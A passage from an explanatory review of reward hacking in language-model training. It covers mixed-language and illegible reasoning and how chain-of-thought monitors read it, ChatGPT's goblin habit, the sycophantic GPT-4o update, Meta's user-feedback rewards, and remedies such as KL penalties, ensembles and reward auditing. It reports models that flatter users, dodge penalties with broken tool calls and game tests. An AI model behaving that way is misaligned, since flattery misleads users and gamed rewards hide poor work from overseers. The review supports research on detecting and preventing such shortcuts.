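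*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that this combination often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words. According to the paper, the policy could earn the judge's reward more easily by reasoning in English and Chinese, its stronger languages, and included just enough of the target language to get past the detector. In one example, Thai words surround fragments of English and broken formulas.

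This was reward hacking, but the model exploited a rule. The judge rewarded similarity to English reasoning, which encouraged the model to use English, and the detector failed to penalize the English. DeepSeek's word count is harder to exploit. A response with 10% English words loses no reward if it passes M-Thinker's detector, but it loses 0.1 under DeepSeek's formula. Similarity to English reasoning is also different from what people prefer in an answer, so this case doesn't show that ordinary preference-trained rewards also encourage English.

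### Hard-to-follow reasoning in other models

Reasoning can become hard to read without changing language. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it harder and harder to understand AI"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, whose job includes reading the reasoning of released and unreleased models. Schoen saw words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become much more frequent during training. Schoen estimated that these words were close to their normal English meanings about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. Schoen's explanation was that nothing in training required the chain of thought to be standard English.

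A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, because it repeats a word for no apparent reason, and sees it as drift in a model with no incentive to write like a person. The inference is reasonable, but both accounts rely on one reader's impressions of selected text.

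Measurements suggest that hard-to-read or mixed-language text was rare in the reasoning models available in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the legibility of reasoning from 0 to 4, where a 4 required every part to be easy to follow and in the language of the prompt. On hard problems that the models had solved correctly, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum, and the lowest of the five models, Qwen3 235B, averaged 97.3%. R1 was the only model that switched languages, sometimes using Chinese.

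These scores probably understate the problem. The benchmarks were mainly in English, where Li and colleagues also found almost no mixing. To measure legibility separately from ability, the researchers left out wrong answers, whose reasoning is more likely to be confused. The five models also didn't include o3.

Readable sentences may still leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) showed much weaker models parts of the chains of thought from 12 models, and measured how often the weaker models could then solve the problem. If each step is useful, a weaker model should succeed well before the end of the chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came near the bottom on this test. It had scored 99.7% for legibility in the study by Emmons and colleagues, although the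 rater in that study noted that its reasoning sometimes omitted the derivation of the answer.

Such gaps make errors harder to catch. When a weak model checked mathematics reasoning for mistakes, it scored 0.85 on R1's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's, where 1 means catching every mistake with no false alarms. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models are among the least useful to weaker ones, but the pattern is inconsistent. Kimi K2 and R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third in usefulness. Longer reasoning also tended to be more useful. The test used no human readers.

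The same study tested whether reward models give higher scores to reasoning that others can use. On problems that all 12 models had solved, scores from three reward models barely correlated with how useful the reasoning was to a weaker model. Two of the three were general reward models trained on preferences. Scoring the chain of thought with such a model might discourage mixed languages or strange vocabulary, but it probably wouldn't encourage the reasoning model to show the missing steps.

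### Unreadable text that earns a higher score

Preference-trained rewards cause other kinds of unreadability, including padded answers, unnecessary jargon and, at the extreme, the garbled Reddit summaries. In those cases the reward model scored the writing higher than readers would have. R1-Zero's reward, by contrast, gave a correct answer the same score whether it was in Chinese or in a mixture of Chinese and English.

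The type of reward doesn't determine which of these will happen. Wen and colleagues' programs became tangled under a rule-based reward, but there the tangling could help a wrong program pass because the rule checked only the two easiest tests. A full set of tests would have removed that advantage but would not have made the programs tidy, since code can pass every test and still be hard to read.

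The cause of poor readability is harder to identify in finished chatbots because most have had both kinds of training. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared text from leading models with paraphrases of it. The models overused several constructions that are harder to read, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and clauses that drop "that", as in "the proof the student wrote". The overuse was smaller in essays than in conversations and varied between models. Raters might have rewarded this style because it sounds expert, or it might have spread without being rewarded.

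Developers could help to distinguish these explanations by using the training reward to score both an answer and a plain-language rewrite of it, as in the audits of reward models. If the harder-to-read version scored higher, the reward would be encouraging the style, and the developer would need to correct the reward. Equal scores would suggest drift, and the developer would need to add a reward for readability, like the one DeepSeek used for language consistency.

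## Shortcuts found in products already in use

Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished chatbot's text why it has a particular habit. Developers can investigate further because they also have the rewards, the training data and the answers the model wrote during training. Since 2025, several developers have published such investigations. These are case studies, so they can document what happened and suggest a cause, but they can't show how common the problem is.

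### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, newly released in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors.

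This rise could have come from the model or from its users, who might, for example, have been asking more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI didn't find it alarming and looked more closely only after GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the prompt, and the increase varied greatly between personalities. PC Gamer gives these figures from OpenAI's chart:

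| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for the word would have spread more evenly. That leaves at least three possible explanations. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may bring up goblins more often. The Nerdy prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", may have encouraged the word, or training for this personality may have rewarded it.

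OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher. Differences between users can't explain this, because the compared answers responded to the same task. This preference would have made mentions of goblins more common during training.

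The evidence is weaker than a matched pair from an audit, because the answers differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or explain why the reward favoured creatures. It also doesn't say whether the reward was a model trained on people's choices or, for example, a language model applying written criteria. The case is therefore good evidence that the style reward was faulty, but the fault may not have come from human raters.

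The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet other personalities mentioned goblins too. When OpenAI tracked samples during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible, since the same network writes all the answers, but another cause acting on both sets of samples would produce the same pattern. The figures from actual use also don't fit this explanation well, because between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but less than doubled under the default one. Differences between real conversations and training prompts may account for this, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the two results differ.

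The habit could also have spread through imitation, because developers often train a model on answers written by earlier models. OpenAI searched the training examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become training examples, and the next round of training makes the word more common still.

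GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit clearly no longer depended on that prompt. Imitation of creature-filled training examples would explain this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the problem, so the faulty reward may also have contributed directly. Distinguishing these causes would require a training run with the same reward but without those examples.

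OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and similar creatures less often. The drop confirms that most of the mentions came from that personality, but it doesn't test whether the reward caused them, because the model hadn't been retrained. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. As a stopgap, it instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

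### The flattering GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because of a more serious problem. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the behaviour clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

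OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback during an attempt to improve the model's default personality. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

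Combining changes to the reward can cause trouble even if each change is harmless alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and two new rewards each score it 0.2 higher. Adding either new reward alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. OpenAI often tests changes separately before combining them, and it says the ones it combined here had each looked beneficial. It gives no weights or scores, so this example shows only how its explanation could work.

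OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. Offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

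The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's usual measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the model. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the reward and the test will both favour it.

OpenAI presents its account of the combined effect as an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which change was responsible.

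### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

Meta ran the kind of controlled comparison missing from the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a response, which users did for only about one response in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, varying only the weight on the hearts reward. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

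| Version | Weight on hearts reward | Hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The farewells arose because users often added a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made responses containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye early. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the aggressive version responded to a series of gibberish messages with repeated farewells.

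The farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of responses would raise the total by only about 2%, but hearts rose 28%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, which they confirmed with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Response length barely changed.

The reward model was fairly good at predicting hearts. Before anyone optimised a chatbot against it, its average scores for ten chatbot versions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. After optimisation, its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the rate of hearts did. The larger problem was that hearts measure only part of what makes an answer good. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual responses from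 false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

This study shows much more convincingly than the GPT-4o episode that rewarding user ratings can change a chatbot's behaviour, because assignment was random and the behaviour changed steadily with the weight. However, the helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they may not match people's judgments. The study also measured cheerfulness and farewells but not whether the model agreed with users' false beliefs.

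Thumbs-up ratings have similar flaws. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on AI characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often skipped the button when the model asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also pressed it at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Some kinds of conversation attracted more positive ratings than others, so a reward model could predict ratings well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. It could also detect a user's satisfaction with earlier replies. Meta used these ratings only to help select examples for imitation, not directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

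### A failed release and two language faults at Meta

In the same project, a reward model rated one new version highly, but the version did not increase user engagement. Meta trained the characters mainly with reward models that had learned from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. For the twelfth of 15 versions, the reward model for user traffic scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. The corresponding figure for internal traffic was only 43.7%. In a week-long A/B test, the number of people engaging with the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), but engagement among those people fell by 2.9%.

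Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the reward for user traffic. The two reward figures disagreed and the reward models quickly went out of date, which both support this conclusion. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' preferences in live chats from that period 60.8% of the time, but in three later batches it did no better than guessing, at 50–51%. Annotators' standards may also have shifted, although Meta tried to keep their instructions consistent.

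The twelfth version also used far more emoji, which Meta mentions as part of what went wrong. But emoji use had already spiked in the eleventh version, which raised engagement among active users by 18.2%, so emoji probably weren't the main cause. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65% and did better, but they also had different training data and annotation guidelines, so their success doesn't show that 65% is the right threshold.

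Another experiment shows that a developer could easily blame the wrong reward for a change in style. Meta removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so the reward model couldn't reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They didn't report testing this by removing emoji from those messages as well. Emoji could instead have spread because they accompanied cheerful wording that the reward model scored highly, as with the headings described earlier.

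Meta also found that its reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. Its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English or added English translations that nobody had requested. Meta collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model and revised the examples used in other stages of training. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

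A reward trained on preferences can therefore favour the wrong language. The symptom differs from R1-Zero's language mixing because a reply entirely in English doesn't mix languages, though a Hindi reply with an added English translation does contain both. Meta corrected several kinds of data at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the problem came from the reward model.

### Rewards from programmers' behaviour

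Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on the reactions of programmers using it and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two shortcuts that this training produced. The paper traces both to the way Cursor turned user data into rewards, and doesn't say that a learned reward model was involved.

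Cursor's Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earned 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success would average −0.4, so having it discarded would give a better result. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

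Clarifying questions can become too rare or too common depending on how a company assigns credit. Meta's users saved their approval for the final answer, so their ratings discouraged such questions. Cursor's reward encouraged them because asking one postponed a possible penalty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which are a nuisance to programmers, but less so for flattery, which early users of the GPT-4o update seemed to like. Wider use exposed the flattery within days, but only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone.

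### Limits of developers' own reports

A rise after a release is weak evidence on its own, because users and their requests also change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, but the largest changes were bigger between releases. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The study didn't cover verbal habits, but it is a reason to rely less on the 175% rise in goblins than on the comparison of reward scores.

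Developers can reduce this problem by having both models reply to the same conversations. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. The method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half. It still can't identify which change in training altered the model.

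Companies also decide what to disclose. OpenAI wrote in its second account of the GPT-4o episode that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that this version won the A/B tests because users returned more often, which OpenAI's accounts don't mention. If the reporting is right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it described.

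The problem may also have started before the April update. The *Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them unusually well. The emails are a reason not to assume that the version OpenAI restored was free of the problem, though they don't establish that this earlier model was sycophantic.

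Published cases are also unlikely to be typical of the shortcuts in chatbots. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, and a company can write about them with little embarrassment. A slight tendency to overstate confidence is much harder to notice, and a company may have little reason to investigate a habit that keeps users coming back.

Even a frank and thorough report may not isolate the cause, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. When a product in use is faulty, the company more urgently needs to restore the old version, or remove everything it suspects, than to train and compare versions that differ in only one way.

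## What attempts to prevent exploitation reveal about its causes

Each remedy for reward hacking rests on a guess about the cause. If policies exploit a reward model because they move too far from their starting point, keeping them closer to it should help. If the reward model's preference for long answers is to blame, removing that preference should help. Success is only weak evidence for the guess, because most remedies change several things at once. A partial failure is often more informative, since it indicates how much exploitation the suspected cause leaves unexplained.

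### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' simulated experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They treated growing answer length as a sign of exploitation and had GPT-4 compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. A heavier penalty prevented excessive length, but GPT-4 also rated the answers lower, and the policy stayed closer to the original model. When the researchers also limited the reward to a fixed range, the weight of the KL penalty made little difference.

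In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on the same models. One test measured sycophancy by how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, PPO without a KL penalty raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6% and a helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2. With the penalty, the figures were 53.8% and 70.1. The penalty prevented 41% of the rise in sycophancy, but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. More than half of the rise in sycophancy remained because a penalty leaves the reward's flaws in place.

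Early stopping also requires developers to know when quality starts to fall, and that point depends on the shortcut. In Beigi and colleagues' run on length, true performance peaked early and then declined. In the sycophancy run, performance and reward rose together for much of training before diverging. They diverged earliest and most abruptly in the coding run, once the policy had discovered how to exploit the tests. A run that mixes such tasks may have no good stopping point, because stopping before the first shortcut takes hold would forgo later improvement on the other tasks.

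### Combining several reward models

Another possible cause is chance. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes because they started from different random settings, and a policy may exploit whatever mistakes its reward model happens to make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found good evidence for this. When they optimised a policy for one reward model, the policy's score from another reward model trained on the same data didn't improve.

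An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance. The table applies them to invented scores from three reward models, with a penalty of half the variance.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
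|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Flattering, overrated by one model | 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Flattering, overrated by all three | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

When only one model overrates flattery, its error here is large enough that the mean still selects the flattering answer, while the two more cautious methods select the frank one. When all three models share the error, every method selects the flattering answer.

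Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single models, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in the final stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why adding members doesn't fix shared errors. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained against its average converges on the best policy for that average. This is the policy the designers wanted if the members' errors cancel out, but if the members share a bias, it is the policy that best exploits that bias.

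The success of ensembles shows that some exploited errors are accidental, but ensembles still fail when the errors come from something their members share, which could be the raters, the choice of comparisons or the base model. Using several base models might cancel some of the inherited differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters make.

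*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even when their members are small add-ons to a shared network. It aims to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

### Separating length from quality

Removing one suspected bias is a more direct test of its role. The ODIN method gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Their sum has to predict people's choices, and training also minimises

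|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This pushes everything related to length into the length score. A further term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The reward model could therefore predict people's choices almost as well without a general preference for length. Eight students then compared answers from ODIN policies with answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The policies were matched on average length, so length alone couldn't decide the result. The students preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, which suggests that the original reward's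 dependence on length had been limiting other improvements.

The correction was less complete than the correlation implies. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. When they preferred the shorter one, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and the corrected model 45.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Across all pairs, *ODIN*'s figures imply that the corrected model chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, down from 78% for the ordinary model but still above the 66% for people.

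A likely reason is that ODIN measures correlation across answers to different prompts, whereas raters and policies choose between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar mismatch in another published correction, which estimates the average relation between length and score and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. On general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

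Fein and colleagues' correction to internal activations did better in the same test. On general requests, it weakened the relation between score and length among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models, and improved the chosen answers for four of them. The two research teams overlap, but they also reported one case where the correction made the chosen answers worse.

### Editing a finished reward model

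Two methods from 2026 try to remove several biases without retraining. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question. When the reward model scores an answer, their method replaces each of these neurons' activity with its median over a set of examples. This is meant to estimate how the model would score two answers if they did not differ in these features.

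In one example, the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. A long, well-formatted answer refers to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a short one correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll. The original reward model scored the made-up explanation slightly higher than the correct one (−3.031 against −3.047), and the edited model scored it lower (−3.125 against −3.063).

The edit made little difference. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by less than 0.2 points for both reward models tested. On pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. A simple length penalty raised the second model's accuracy on those pairs to 59.6%, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% on pairs where the better answer had the more attractive style.

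Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids such trade-offs, but that may be mostly because it changes less. When they trained chatbots on the edited reward models' choices, most win rates improved, but the average answer length changed by at most about 2%. The reward models probably represent length in many more neurons than the method edits, which would explain why silencing the most obvious ones left most of the bias in place.

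*BiasReducer* edits the reward model's last layer, which turns internal activations into a score. It identifies which activation patterns accompany attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then reduces the layer's weight on those patterns. For each new set of answers, it selects the attributes that seem to affect the scores most. On pairs of answers from Arena in which people had rejected the longer one, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That test can't detect overcorrection, so the training results are more useful.

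The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO against the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers.

| Policy and reward model | Average words | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 301 | 3.85 |
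| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 291 | 4.01 |

For each policy, only the reward differed between the two training runs, so the edited attributes must have caused much of the extra length. The judged gain in quality didn't depend on that length. The evaluation covered quality, verbosity and sycophancy but didn't test factual accuracy separately.

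However, no single bias accounted for the errors, and the most useful edits varied across reward models and datasets. On the Arena pairs, choosing one edit for each dataset raised accuracy by 15.7 points, compared with 10.1 for the fixed edit that had worked best on the original data. The method can also correct only attributes its developers have listed in advance.

### Using exploits to correct the reward

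If exploitation arises because the policy's answers differ from those in the preference data, developers could collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. Chen and colleagues call this the more straightforward remedy, but warn that it can be expensive and depends on reliable raters. In simulated experiments by Wolf and colleagues, repeated rounds of retraining reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

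Beigi and colleagues deliberately produced exploits by training a policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a classifier, the Auditor. They then used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model and trained a new policy against the retrained model. In a separate run, they kept the original reward model and used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers.

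| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO, no remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Retraining led to almost the same helpfulness as the KL penalty but much less sycophancy. One would expect this if the new examples corrected some of the reward model's errors, whereas the penalty only restrained the policy. Even with retraining, sycophancy ended 9 points above its starting level. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. Their comparison included only one round of retraining, so it doesn't show how much additional rounds would help.

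The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine. Training then multiplies the reward by A raised to a power, which was 2 for sycophancy. With a power of 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are positive, because moving a negative reward closer to zero would raise it.

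Those two probabilities were the Auditor's averages for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all chosen for their high scores. The reward model gave the two groups average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. Its activations therefore contained information about exploitation that its final score didn't reflect, which fits BiasReducer's success in editing only the last layer. But the genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have partly learned to recognise the Hacker's style. The lower sycophancy after training is better evidence that the Auditor detected something more general.

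Some exploits also seem to share a basis. Training a Hacker only on coding raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded agreement. An Auditor trained on length reduced the sycophancy rate after PPO from 72.4% to 42.1%.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If raters consistently prefer persuasive false answers, the Auditor may learn to treat them as genuine. Their coding results also need some caution, because the paper describes true performance as collapsing below its starting level under ordinary PPO, but the reported success rate on hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. The two statements may refer to different points in training.

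### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

All these remedies can remove one shortcut and leave the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", and their length-penalty experiment, mentioned earlier, demonstrates it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model's score minus a charge for length:

score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

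They trained four times at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), using different random seeds, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on factual questions without answer options from TriviaQA. The model also stated how likely each of its TriviaQA answers was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
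|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

At the penalty's strongest setting, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because the model was wrong more often. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. A separate test of sycophancy found no significant change.

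The runs at λ = 0 are good evidence that the penalty caused this decline, but the size of the effect is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the smaller drop at λ = 4 could be chance. The penalty at λ = 8 was also severe, since cutting 34 tokens added 2.7 points of reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap that large between two answers means raters would choose the better one 94% of the time.

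Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges because they add words and reward models already score them lower. This would explain the higher confidence, but it explains the additional wrong answers less well. They didn't test whether the reward for confidence was stronger in the new policy's answers, or whether the policy refused more questions, so the harm is better established than the proposed mechanism. The experiment also used only one reward model, one starting policy and one set of training prompts.

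Other findings make substitution plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers got worse late in training despite a length penalty, and the policy became overcautious, refusing too much. They also analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so penalising length could favour undeserved support.

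### Why a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction

An example adapted from Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows how a correction can pass every test on a fixed set of answers and still fail. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality matters. The correction removes length from the score. In the test answers, the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. The score no longer depends on length, and it still depends on the other two features exactly as before.

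The effect on a policy depends on how the features go together in that policy's own answers. If long answers tend to be good ones, rewarding length had also been raising quality, and removing the reward for length takes that benefit away. When the features follow bell curves, the correction changes the average of each other feature by

−(its correlation with length)/β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The table shows four starting policies, with β = 1.

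| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
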